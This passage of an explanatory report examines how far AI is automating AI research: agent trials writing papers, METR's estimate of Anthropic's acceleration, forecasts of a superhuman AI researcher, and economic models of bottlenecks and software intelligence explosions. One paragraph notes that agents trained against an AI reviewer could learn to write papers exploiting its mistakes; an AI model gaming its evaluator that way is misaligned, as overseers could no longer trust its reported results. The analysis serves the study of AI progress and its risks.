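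Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had $3,000 to spend on calls to the model, separate credits for GPU experiments, and full access to the web. It had five days, and the organisers later added a sixth. It could also send its drafts to AI reviewers.

Both papers failed, with the one on personas scoring 2 on a scale from 1 to 6 and the one on tables scoring 1. The reviewers found the experiments poorly motivated and the writing very hard to follow. In the second paper, the agent tested a few signals inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal existed.

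The agents handled the engineering almost perfectly. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken GPU environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and they needed help with only one software bug. Before the trial, 9 of the 11 project collaborators who answered a question about this expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

The agents' problems began when they chose a direction. Their first ideas resembled those of the human authors, but the agents rejected the most ambitious ones within ten hours, after small, inconclusive tests. One agent had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. Neither agent fundamentally changed its approach after that, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

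The AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human experts later found. Across 15 rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats rather than reconsidering their approach. They did not hide bad results, and they dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them.

The trial covered only two questions, too few to show how often agents fail at open-ended research. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a different harness and saw nearly all the same failures, so the failures weren't limited to one model. But labs have released stronger models since, and much of the work that improves AI may consist of raising well-defined scores rather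 than answering open questions.

### The speed of a whole laboratory

Evaluators can measure how fast a company's models improve instead of adding up separate tasks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) does this using internal data that METR's staff examined over 11 weeks. Its main measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

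thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the main findings at length. Since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This is roughly two years of earlier progress in one year. METR's overall judgement is that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3.

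METR's estimate depends on its method of analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across alternative methods, and 1.4 when the data include other developers' models. The index also favours tasks that are easy to verify, and progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. However, estimates based only on public data can miss a speed-up. Anthropic's earlier estimate was 1.7, and METR's was higher because it included models Anthropic had not yet released.

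Determining how much of the acceleration AI caused is harder. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It also thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures by April 2026, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A new kind of model can therefore make an index rise faster even if AI does none of the research.

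Outsiders can't properly check METR's attribution, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to verify, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on the judgement of a few people. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), critics also question how well METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs.

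METR's access revealed information that the public could not have learned otherwise. In August 2026, Anthropic had publicly said that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version of the same document. The public wording was technically correct but suggested a smaller acceleration than the private figures did.

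Less information is available about OpenAI. In July 2026 the company announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues note that the 81-page document describing GPT-5.6 Sol's capabilities and risks doesn't mention this. The newsletter post *2027*, by therandomarchivist, reports that OpenAI has since classified GPT-6.2 Astra as "High" for AI self-improvement. This label means OpenAI thinks the model has passed a threshold, but outsiders can't tell from it how much of any task the model can do.

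*Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) found that leading laboratories do not systematically report how much of their research AI does, how much computing power goes to experiments that AI directs, or how many improvements come from AI's ideas. Chan and colleagues propose metrics that would fill some of these gaps.

| Metric | What it could help to show |
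|---|---|
| Researchers' use of their time | Which tasks people still do |
| Number of research staff | Whether AI is replacing researchers or adding to their work |
| Capital's share of research spending | Whether money is moving from salaries to computing |
| Division of computing power | How much goes to research and how much to other uses |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Whether AI is starting to set direction |
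| Later reviews of missed errors | Whether people can still check AI's work |

Any of these measures could mislead if used alone. For example, the number of researchers might fall because a company is short of money. If the number fell while the company spent more on computing and gave AI more of the important decisions, automation would be a much more likely explanation. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies give governments the more sensitive figures in confidence, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. That would partly address McCandlish's concern about helping competitors.

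### The forecasts of November 2026

METR's estimate quickly changed some prominent forecasts. On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published it, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They mean, roughly, an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than employ the best human researchers without any AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had expected this soonest, had previously given it a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. The AI Futures Project's forecasters also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

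Lifland and colleagues start from METR's figures. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the extra 0.9, then AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. They calculate that this is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They then extrapolate in several ways, all of which imply much faster progress soon.

The same calculation gives very different answers across METR's range. AI alone would make progress 1.24 times as fast if the total acceleration is 1.3, and 2.6 times as fast if it is 3. The 80 per cent figure is also a guess. METR's report was the biggest reason for the new forecasts, though not the only one, so its uncertainties and redactions affect the forecasts too. thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that timelines should be shorter but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at slightly under 50 per cent.

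METR also found no evidence of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation. Most of what it measured was people working faster with AI's help. Anthropic's staff told METR that fully autonomous work by AI still contributed less, although there were signs it would soon contribute more. The forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 therefore depends on AI soon learning to do the part of research that people still direct.

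### Why research taste lags behind execution

The most direct test of research taste so far uses Anthropic's records of 129 moments from early 2026 at which a researcher working with Claude had pursued a direction that turned out to be a detour. Anthropic showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better. The suggestion from Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, was judged better 51 per cent of the time. For Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, the figure was 64 per cent.

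Chance could move a result on 129 moments by about 8 percentage points either way, so 64 per cent is probably a real advantage on this set. But Anthropic chose these moments because the researcher had gone wrong. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20 per cent of the time. If both rates held in general, a model would match researchers overall only if the researchers went wrong in more than two-thirds of their decisions. The judge could also see the consequences of the researcher's choice, but not any problems the model's suggestion would have caused, because nobody had tried it.

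The increase from 51 to 64 per cent is therefore more informative than the 64 per cent itself. Even so, choosing the next step in a debugging session requires much less taste than choosing a research programme.

AI is probably better at execution than at choosing research directions because execution provides quick and reliable feedback. Developers can train a model on millions of small coding tasks and automatically reward the solutions that pass the tests. Choosing a research direction brings much slower feedback, and even a success may be due more to luck than to judgement. Scientists also publish few of their failed projects, so a model has fewer examples of bad choices to learn from. For the same reasons, evaluators have few good tests of research taste, and they may miss some progress.

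The gap could last. Anthropic acknowledges that more data and computing power may not give AI the judgement of a great researcher, and that this might require a new kind of architecture. The shadow evaluations give this view some support, because the agents kept to their weak approaches even though they had the AI reviewers' criticisms and plenty of money and time to start again.

AI could also acquire taste later, as it has acquired other abilities. Chan and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. Judging an idea is easier than having one, but if an AI reviewer could reliably recognise good research, a laboratory could train agents by rewarding them for work the reviewer rated highly, much as it now rewards them for code that passes tests.

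The disagreement therefore depends partly on whether AI reviewers are already good enough for this. The shadow evaluations can't settle that question because both of the agents' papers were bad, and a reviewer that rejected every paper would have done as well as one with excellent judgement. Testing the same reviewers on a mix of strong and weak unpublished papers would help tell the two apart. Even a reviewer that passed this test might not be good enough for training, because agents could learn to write papers that exploit its mistakes.

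Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their trial with newer models and more papers. If the new agents respond to a bad review by trying a different approach, taste is probably just developing later than other skills. If they only run more experiments and write clearer papers around the same weak idea, the gap in taste is more likely to last.

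## Calculating the overall speed-up from the tasks

If AI makes some research tasks much faster and doesn't change others, the research as a whole speeds up by less than the tasks that sped up most. How much less depends on how long each task used to take. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, with 80 hours of engineering and 20 of judgement, such as choosing experiments and deciding when to stop. AI makes the engineering 10 times faster and doesn't help with the judgement. The engineering now takes 8 hours and the judgement still takes 20, so the project takes 28 hours. The overall speed-up is 100/28, or about 3.6.

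### Amdahl's law

The same reasoning works for any list of tasks that people do one after another. Let task *i* take a fraction *f*ᵢ of the original time, and let AI make it *s*ᵢ times as fast, so that it now takes *f*ᵢ/*s*ᵢ. Adding up the new times and dividing the old total, which is 1, by the new one gives

overall speed-up = 1 / (*f*₁/*s*₁ + *f*₂/*s*₂ + ... + *f*ₙ/*s*ₙ).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much faster a whole program runs when one part of it is sped up. The law implies that the project's speed-up could never exceed a factor of 5, because even if the engineering took no time, the project would still need 20 hours of judgement.

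Now suppose someone looks at the engineering more closely and finds that 60 of the 80 hours are spent on coding, which AI makes 10 times faster, and 20 on debugging large training runs, which it makes only twice as fast.

| Task | Old hours | Speed-up | New hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 60 | 10 | 6 |
| Debugging large runs | 20 | 2 | 10 |
| Judgement | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 2.8 | 36 |

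The speed-up falls from 3.6 to 2.8, although the laboratory and its AI are the same, because the earlier calculation applied the speed-up for coding to all engineering. The 80 hours of engineering shrink to 16, so engineering as a whole is 5 times faster, and using 5 in the two-task calculation also gives 2.8. A short list of broad tasks is therefore accurate enough if researchers measure the whole of each task, but it exaggerates the speed-up if they measure only the part that AI does best, which is often the part with a good benchmark.

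Averaging the speed-ups of 10 and 2, weighted by the old hours, gives 8, which is still too high because the slow part takes up most of the remaining time. In the longer list, making coding instantaneous would raise the overall speed-up only from 2.8 to 3.3, while doubling the speed of judgement would raise it to 3.8.

The formula needs the time shares from before AI arrived, because the shares go out of date. With the new shares, in which judgement takes up 56 per cent of the 36 hours, the formula would give a speed-up of 1.4, half the true figure. Multiplying each new share by its task's speed-up and adding the results gives the correct overall speed-up.

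Amdahl's law also assumes that the project contains the same tasks in the same amounts as before, done in sequence. If a researcher can write the next experiment while the last one runs, the project's duration depends on the longest chain of dependent tasks rather than the sum of all tasks. The formula also does not account for a laboratory that replaces judgement with coding and computing power by running many cheap tests instead of choosing between them.

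### Research labour and computing power

Economists allow for such replacement with a constant-elasticity production function. Let *L* be research labour, whether human or AI, and *K* the computing power available for experiments. Research output *Y* is then given by

*Y*ʳ = *aK*ʳ + (1 − *a*)*L*ʳ, with *r* = 1 − 1/σ.

Here *a* is the weight on computing power and σ is the elasticity of substitution. Suppose the two inputs have equal weight and both start at 1, so that output is also 1, and labour then rises to 100 while computing power stays fixed. If the inputs are perfect substitutes, σ is infinite and *r* is 1, so output is the average of 1 and 100, or about 50. If σ is 1, the formula becomes *Y* = √(*KL*), and output is 10. If σ is 0.5, *r* is −1 and 1/*Y* = ½ + ½/100, so output is only about 2.

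| Elasticity | Labour × 4 | Labour × 100 | Labour × 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | 2.5 | 50 | 5,000 |
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.8 | 1.9 | 5.3 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

If the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power is below 1, extra labour can raise output only up to a ceiling, but that ceiling may be high. With equal weights, the ceiling is 2 at an elasticity of 0.5, 16 at 0.8 and 512 at 0.9. Evidence that the elasticity is below 1 therefore shows that limited computing power will eventually stop the gains from extra labour, but not that it will do so soon.

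The rows are also hard to tell apart at today's speeds. In March 2026 Anthropic's research staff estimated their own gain from AI at about 4 times, for which the table gives an overall speed-up of 1.6 to 2.5 times. METR's later figures imply that AI alone had made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast, but the range around that estimate is wide enough to fit every row. So a laboratory could collect good data on its current speed-up and still not know whether a hundred times the labour would make its progress 2 times or 50 times as fast.

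### Evidence from four laboratories

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to estimate the elasticity from how laboratories spend money. A buyer who can easily substitute one input for another will switch heavily to whichever becomes cheaper. If wages double relative to the price of computing, and a laboratory responds by doubling its computing power per employee, the elasticity is 1. A larger response means a higher elasticity. The data consist of 27 observations covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek in various years between 2014 and 2024.

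They calculated the elasticity in two ways. With raw computing power as the input, it was 2.58, so labour and computing power can easily replace each other. Using instead the number of experiments a laboratory can run at close to the size of its leading models, they got −0.10, which is impossible in their model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the number of experiments also rises.

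The estimates differ because computing became cheaper while experiments became more expensive. If the price of a unit of computing falls to a tenth but leading models need 100 times as much of it, an experiment at that scale costs 10 times as much. Something like this happened at the four laboratories, where computing became much cheaper compared with wages and near-frontier experiments became more expensive. Meanwhile, wages made up a shrinking share of spending. If the laboratories were buying computing, they were shifting their spending toward the input that had become cheaper, which suggests that it can substitute for labour. If they were buying experiments, they were spending a growing share on an input whose price was rising, as buyers do when they cannot replace it with something else.

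Neither estimate is solid. The headcounts don't separate researchers from other employees, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume, from one news report about OpenAI in 2024, that every laboratory's research computing was always a third of its training computing. This assumption weakens the estimate based on experiments most, because it makes research computing rise in proportion to training computing, which the calculation holds constant. But if the estimate based on raw computing were right, taking the size of leading models into account should hardly have changed it. Calculating the price of computing differently also lowers that estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, which is on the other side of 1.

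The underlying question of whether progress depends on experiments near the size of the leading models matters more than either number. If small experiments are enough, cheap AI labour can achieve a lot with a fixed stock of chips. Even a precise estimate from these years would describe laboratories where staff and computing power grew together, so it might not hold for a laboratory whose research labour rose a hundredfold in a year while its chips stayed the same.

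### How broad and how good the AI is

A production function with one kind of labour doesn't show that AI is better at some tasks than others. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) accounts for this with a model that has three main quantities: the share of research tasks that machines can do, how productive the machines are at those tasks, and how strongly the tasks limit one another. In the model, a laboratory divides a fixed budget between people and machines to make the fastest progress it can.

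The strength of the bottlenecks in his main example corresponds to an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks. This matches the typical value he and a colleague estimated in an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields. But they used differences between the people in research teams, so the estimate may not apply to differences between people and machines.

About a third of research spending in the United States and other rich countries goes on things other than labour. Suppose AI did everything this third pays for and became infinitely good at it. Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of 1.5, since two-thirds of the work remains. Jones's model gives 2.25, because two effects multiply. At an elasticity of 0.5, an unlimited supply of AI's work makes up a little for the scarcity of everything else, which makes progress 1.5 times as fast. The laboratory can also move the freed third of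 its budget to the remaining tasks, which speeds up progress by another factor of 1.5.

Most of this gain comes from making the machines 10 times as productive, which gives a speed-up of 1.7. Making them 100 times as productive gives 2.0. If AI can do only half of the machine tasks, because the others need buildings or particle accelerators, even infinite productivity at that half gives a speed-up of just 1.44.

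Extending AI to tasks that people now do has a much larger effect. The figures below are again for the case where AI is infinitely good at every task it performs.

| Share of human tasks that AI takes over | Highest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 |
| 25% | 4 |
| 50% | 9 |
| 90% | 225 |

To make progress ten times faster, then, AI has to take over slightly more than half of the human tasks, however good it is at the others. Even an AI that could do every task would not speed up a laboratory on a fixed budget if it cost as much per result as a person.

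The highest figures depend heavily on the elasticity. If tasks could not replace one another at all, automating 90 per cent of the human ones would give a maximum speed-up of 15 instead of 225. The one-third share would also differ in an AI laboratory, which spends heavily on chips. Jones expects very capable AI to multiply progress enormously in fields that consist almost entirely of thinking, such as pure mathematics and software design, and much less in fields that depend on experiments, such as drug development. AI research involves a great deal of both thinking and experiments.

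### Weak links

Economists often describe these limits by comparing production to a chain, which is only as strong as its weakest link. In statistical research, Charles Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Benjamin Jones estimates that inverting one large matrix by hand would take him his whole life, while his computer does it in a minute, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. He takes this as a sign that research fields have strong bottlenecks, and it is good evidence that a huge gain on one narrow task can have a small effect on the whole. It is weaker evidence about AI that takes over many tasks in quick succession, because software for inverting matrices never became able to choose hypotheses.

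The weak-link argument looks more hopeful in light of past automation. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) finds that, on individual tasks in the United States, the productivity of machines has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of people. The main benefit of automating a task is therefore replacing a slowly improving worker with a rapidly improving machine. The gain may be small at first and grow large later.

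Whether weak links stop an acceleration depends on how quickly the human share of the work shrinks. With an elasticity of 0.5 and unlimited AI, the maximum speed-up is 1 divided by the square of that share. If people always keep half of the work, research can go at most 4 times as fast, but if their share halves every year, the limit quadruples every year.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, reach a similar conclusion for the whole economy. In their simplest model, automating 13 per cent of tasks in every sector is enough for explosive growth. That model has an elasticity of 1, which rules out weak links by assumption, so the 13 per cent is not a forecast. They believe weak links matter in reality and would make growth trail off if automation stopped at a fixed share. They also show that automating new tasks fast enough can offset this slowdown.

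*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) relates the overall speed-up to METR's time horizons. If AI can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it, and if a laboratory's work is spread over task lengths as in METR's set of 96 test tasks, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work people still do. If people did half of the work at first, they would do 20 per cent after one doubling and 8 per cent after two. At an elasticity of 0.5, the limit on the overall speed-up would rise from 4-fold to 25-fold and then to about 156-fold.

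The weak point is the assumption that short tasks are easy for AI. A researcher may need only ten minutes to decide which experiment to run, but that decision may be harder for AI than twelve hours of coding. METR's tasks are also mostly software problems with clear answers. If the remaining human work consists of brief but difficult judgements, the time horizon could keep doubling while the share of work left to humans hardly fell.

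A laboratory that raises the limit may still not get near it, because it needs enough AI labour to do the automated tasks. Suppose a laboratory employs 1,000 researchers and has enough chips to run AI equivalent to another 1,000. If the AI takes on more tasks, less of it is available for each one, and total research labour still cannot exceed the equivalent of 2,000 researchers. To go further with the same chips, the AI has to use less computing power or get better at each task. Tadepalli therefore requires two kinds of progress for a self-sustaining acceleration: AI must take over more tasks, and it must get more done with the same chips. Both happen fast enough in 49 per cent of simulations that draw on published estimates. Tadepalli stresses that this figure is not a probability, because the estimates are too rough and the model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments. In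 most of the simulations that failed, AI took over new tasks quickly enough, but the computing power it needed did not fall enough.

### Limits on parallel research

The calculation so far has assumed that doubling the number of AI researchers doubles the supply of research labour. But two teams can make the same discovery, and many economic models account for this duplication by raising labour to a power below 1. With a power of 0.5, for instance, 100 times as many researchers make progress 10 times as fast, and 10,000 times as many make it 100 times as fast. Returns diminish in these models, but there is no limit to how fast progress can become with enough researchers.

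Phil Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, rejects this last step in the paper *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*. He summarises the argument in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026), using the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because somebody has to find an improvement, install it and test it, and the next improvement may depend on the result.

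He calls the means of dividing, coordinating and recombining research "parallelization technology". It includes software that lets a team of AI agents share a project, and a simulator that lets engineers test many changes at once. At any given time, this technology limits how much research labour is useful. For example, if a laboratory's methods can keep only 1,000 agents usefully busy, running 10,000 achieves no more. If the number of agents then rises tenfold each year while better methods double the useful number each year, the laboratory will have a million agents after two years, but only 4,000 of them will be adding anything.

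The effect of this limit on an intelligence explosion depends on how quickly the methods improve. If they keep pace with the supply of researchers, the limit has no effect. If they improve more slowly than that supply but faster than the technology the research produces, an explosion still happens, but later. If they improve just fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it rise indefinitely.

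Trammell sees two sources of the limit in AI research. Training runs contain calculations that have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs at once but do not shorten each run. The agents also have to avoid duplicating work, learn from one another's results and combine their contributions. AI has advantages in coordination because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs without years of training. He therefore expects a large jump in how many researchers can work together when AI replaces people, but a single jump doesn't remove the limit. Copies of one model also think alike. In his example, a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr.

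*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) goes further and treats real insight as entirely serial. On this view, extra copies contribute nothing to a new architecture or training method, though an AI that thinks 100 times faster than a person could produce a year's worth of insight in a few days. The claim about copies seems too strong, because separate agents can try several promising approaches at once, which raises the chance that at least one succeeds. The claim about speed leaves out the time experiments take. If half of the year is spent waiting for training runs, then by Amdahl's law thinking 100 times faster only roughly doubles the pace.

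Nobody has measured how many agents can usefully work on one problem. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and comparing their progress over a fixed period. This would show how many agents a group can have before new ones mostly duplicate work, and whether better coordination software changes that number. The number might be larger than for open-ended research because the problem would have a clear score.

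### How the bottleneck moves

When AI removes one limit, another takes its place. For example, a laboratory might put every change to its models through four stages. Each week, people can write code for 10 changes, review 30, and prepare and interpret experiments for 60, and the laboratory has enough chips to test 100.

| What AI takes over | Changes completed per week | Stage that now sets the limit |
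|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | Coding |
| Coding | 30 | Review |
| Coding and review | 60 | Preparing and interpreting experiments |
| Coding, review and experiments | 100 | Computing power |

Suppose that AI can handle 200 changes a week at any stage it takes over. In the second row, coding is 20 times faster, but the laboratory's output only triples. Each later step brings a smaller gain, and after the last one, better coding agents don't raise output unless they also save computing. A forecaster who saw only the first step might expect the next to bring the same gain. Seeing overwhelmed reviewers just before AI took over review, a forecaster might wrongly conclude that the gains had ended.

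In a real laboratory, engineers who no longer write code could help with reviews, so the first step would probably more than triple output. But the agents also need chips that could otherwise run tests. If they used a fifth of the laboratory's computing power, only 80 tests a week would remain. An OpenAI chart that Simon Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog shows the median researcher spending about $600 a day on coding agents in late August 2026, up from almost nothing in February. The chart does not show whether this spending displaced any experiments, but at a company with a fixed supply of chips it would eventually have to.

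It is hard to know which limit comes next. METR's view of Anthropic's bottlenecks kept shifting, perhaps because the bottlenecks changed and perhaps because they are hard to identify even from inside the company. METR's note on the economics of self-improvement lists shortages of data, training compute, inference compute and experiments as reasons an acceleration might fizzle out, but METR's researchers do not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming.

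### Getting more from each experiment

The main reply to the argument from computing power is that better researchers need fewer experiments. Whitfill and Wu mention that labour might replace computing because researchers can choose and design their experiments more carefully. Suppose a laboratory has enough computing power for ten large experiments a month, and one in ten succeeds. If better researchers raise the success rate to three in ten, the same chips produce three successes a month instead of one. If the researchers can also stop failing runs a quarter of the way through, the average run uses less than half of its planned computing. The laboratory can then start about 21 runs a month and expect about six successes.

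Small experiments could save much more compute. A researcher who can reliably predict how a change will work in a leading model from a test a thousandth of the size can run a thousand tests with the compute needed for one at full size. Whitfill and Wu treat this skill as constant in their calculation based on experiments. If AI researchers became better at it than people are, the same chips would support a larger number of useful experiments each year, and an elasticity near zero would limit progress less.

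More efficient training does not have the same effect. If a new method halves the computing needed for a given result, the laboratory will probably use it to train a more capable leading model with the chips it has. Experiments close to that model's scale then use the same share of the chips as before, so the laboratory can run only as many of them as it did before.

The reply also depends more on the quality of researchers than on their number, but the usual models treat the two as interchangeable. Tadepalli points out that, in these models, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If that is wrong, a hundred times as many ordinary AI researchers might soon be limited by a laboratory's chips, while a few with exceptional research taste could get far more out of the same chips. This makes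 the simple calculation with 100 times the labour too pessimistic about an AI with excellent taste.

However, research taste seems to be the skill AI acquires most slowly, and even with excellent taste, some large runs would still be necessary. In the meantime, an AI that codes far better than it chooses experiments will make the chip shortage worse, because it can produce experiments much faster than it can tell which are worth running.

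## Testing whether each improvement pays for the next

If AI doubles the speed of a laboratory's research, the speed-up sustains itself only if the extra research improves the AI's research ability enough to offset the growing difficulty of the work. Chalmers assumes that it does in his proportionality thesis, that more intelligent systems are proportionately better designers. Yudkowsky later described the issue in economic terms, as the "returns on cognitive reinvestment". An AI or a company uses thought to get more thought, through better algorithms or more and faster chips, and the return is how much it gets relative to how much it used.

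The philosopher David Thorstad objects that ideas get harder to find, and he doubts that machines would avoid this problem. Computer chips are the standard example. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that keeping chip density doubling on schedule took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

The same example shows that rising difficulty alone doesn't rule out accelerating progress. Research effort grew 18-fold, or just over four doublings, while chip density doubled about 20 times. Ideas got much harder to find, yet each doubling of effort still produced about five doublings of density. If chips had done all the work of improving chips, research effort would have grown as fast as density did, and progress would have accelerated. For the objection to hold, difficulty has to rise faster than the ability to deal with it.

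### The growth equation

Most recent models of this race start from one that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let *A* be software efficiency, meaning how much an AI system can do with a given amount of computing, and let *L* be research labour. Efficiency then improves at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1 − β).

The constant δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is 1 if researchers never duplicate one another's work, and lower if they do. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as efficiency rises. If the number of human researchers is fixed and β is above 0, the percentage growth rate keeps falling.

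Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, *C*. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on those chips, so *L* = *C* × *A*. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

d*A*/d*t* = δ × *C*^λ × *A*^(1 + λ − β).

Dividing by *A* gives a percentage growth rate proportional to *A*^(λ − β). This rate rises with *A* if λ is greater than β, that is, if λ/β exceeds 1. In this model, that is the condition under which Chalmers's proportional gains more than sustain themselves.

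The philosopher Toby Ord works through this derivation in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. He calls the result an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion, rather than an intelligence explosion, because the AI researchers become more numerous but not cleverer. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because the AI could also work on becoming more intelligent whenever that was more productive.

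Researchers define *r* differently, so its values can't always be compared directly across papers. Ord uses it for the exponent 1 + λ − β, while several others use it for the ratio λ/β. Both pass 1 when λ equals β, but their values can differ elsewhere. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.2, the exponent is 1.4 and the ratio is 3.

Each time efficiency doubles, the growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(λ − β). The table below is based on the assumptions that λ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes one month.

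| β | λ/β | Each doubling compared with the last | Time to a 1,000-fold gain | Time to a million-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | About 7% quicker | 7.5 months | 11 months |
| 0.6 | 1 | The same | 10 months | 20 months |
| 0.75 | 0.8 | About 11% slower | 17 months | 64 months |

In the top row, the doublings get so short that the model reaches infinity after about 15 months. In the bottom row, growth keeps slowing but still produces a thousandfold gain in under a year and a half. Anyone inside the laboratory would find it hard to tell the rows apart early on, because a difference of 7 or 11 per cent between one doubling and the next is small compared with the errors in measuring software progress.

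The ratio alone doesn't determine the speed. If λ were 1 and β were 0.83, the ratio would still be 1.2, but each doubling would take about 11 per cent less time than the last, instead of 7 per cent less.

### Estimates of the ratio

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson tried to estimate λ/β in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Their example is an AI that writes one research paper a month and doubles its efficiency after two papers, so the same chips can run two AIs. If the next two doublings take 6 and 18 papers, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If the next two instead take 3 and 4.5 papers, the three doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, so progress speeds up. This happens when the number of papers needed for each doubling grows by less than a factor of two.

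Researchers can estimate the same ratio from human work, before AI does the research, by counting how many times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. Forethought collected central estimates for several fields, mostly from Epoch AI.

| Field | Doublings of efficiency per doubling of research |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
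| Learning by trial and error from less data | 1.6 |
| Solving logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

The figure for algorithms in general is very rough. It comes from dividing a typical efficiency gain of 28 per cent a year by growth of about 7 per cent a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. Eth and Davidson give more weight to image recognition, where the range is 0.8 to 2.4. They then allow for gains not included in the efficiency figures, such as better harnesses and entirely new abilities, and their best guess is about 1 to 4.

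All of this happened while laboratories were buying more chips every year. For fixed hardware, Eth and Davidson lower their guess to between 0.5 and 2, so the evidence allows either outcome. A later Forethought paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), gives about a 60 per cent chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one.

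The reduction for fixed hardware may be too small. Suppose computing power accounts for two-thirds of research effort and labour for one-third, with an elasticity of substitution of 1 between them. If only labour grows, each doubling of labour adds a third of a doubling to research effort, so λ/β has to exceed 3. The guess of 1 to 4 would then be equivalent to about 0.3 to 1.3 measured against the original threshold of 1. With an elasticity below 1, which Whitfill and Wu could neither establish nor rule out, a fixed supply of experiments would eventually stop the acceleration whatever λ/β was. Eth and Davidson reply that the supply would not be fixed, because better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. They also note that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power.

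The data are poor for both parts of the ratio. Several estimates measure research effort by the number of published papers, which misses ideas borrowed from other fields, such as residual connections, which came from image recognition and are now used in language models. Counting only the companies' own staff and chips leaves out academic research, which has probably grown more slowly. That would overstate the growth of research effort and make the ratio too low.

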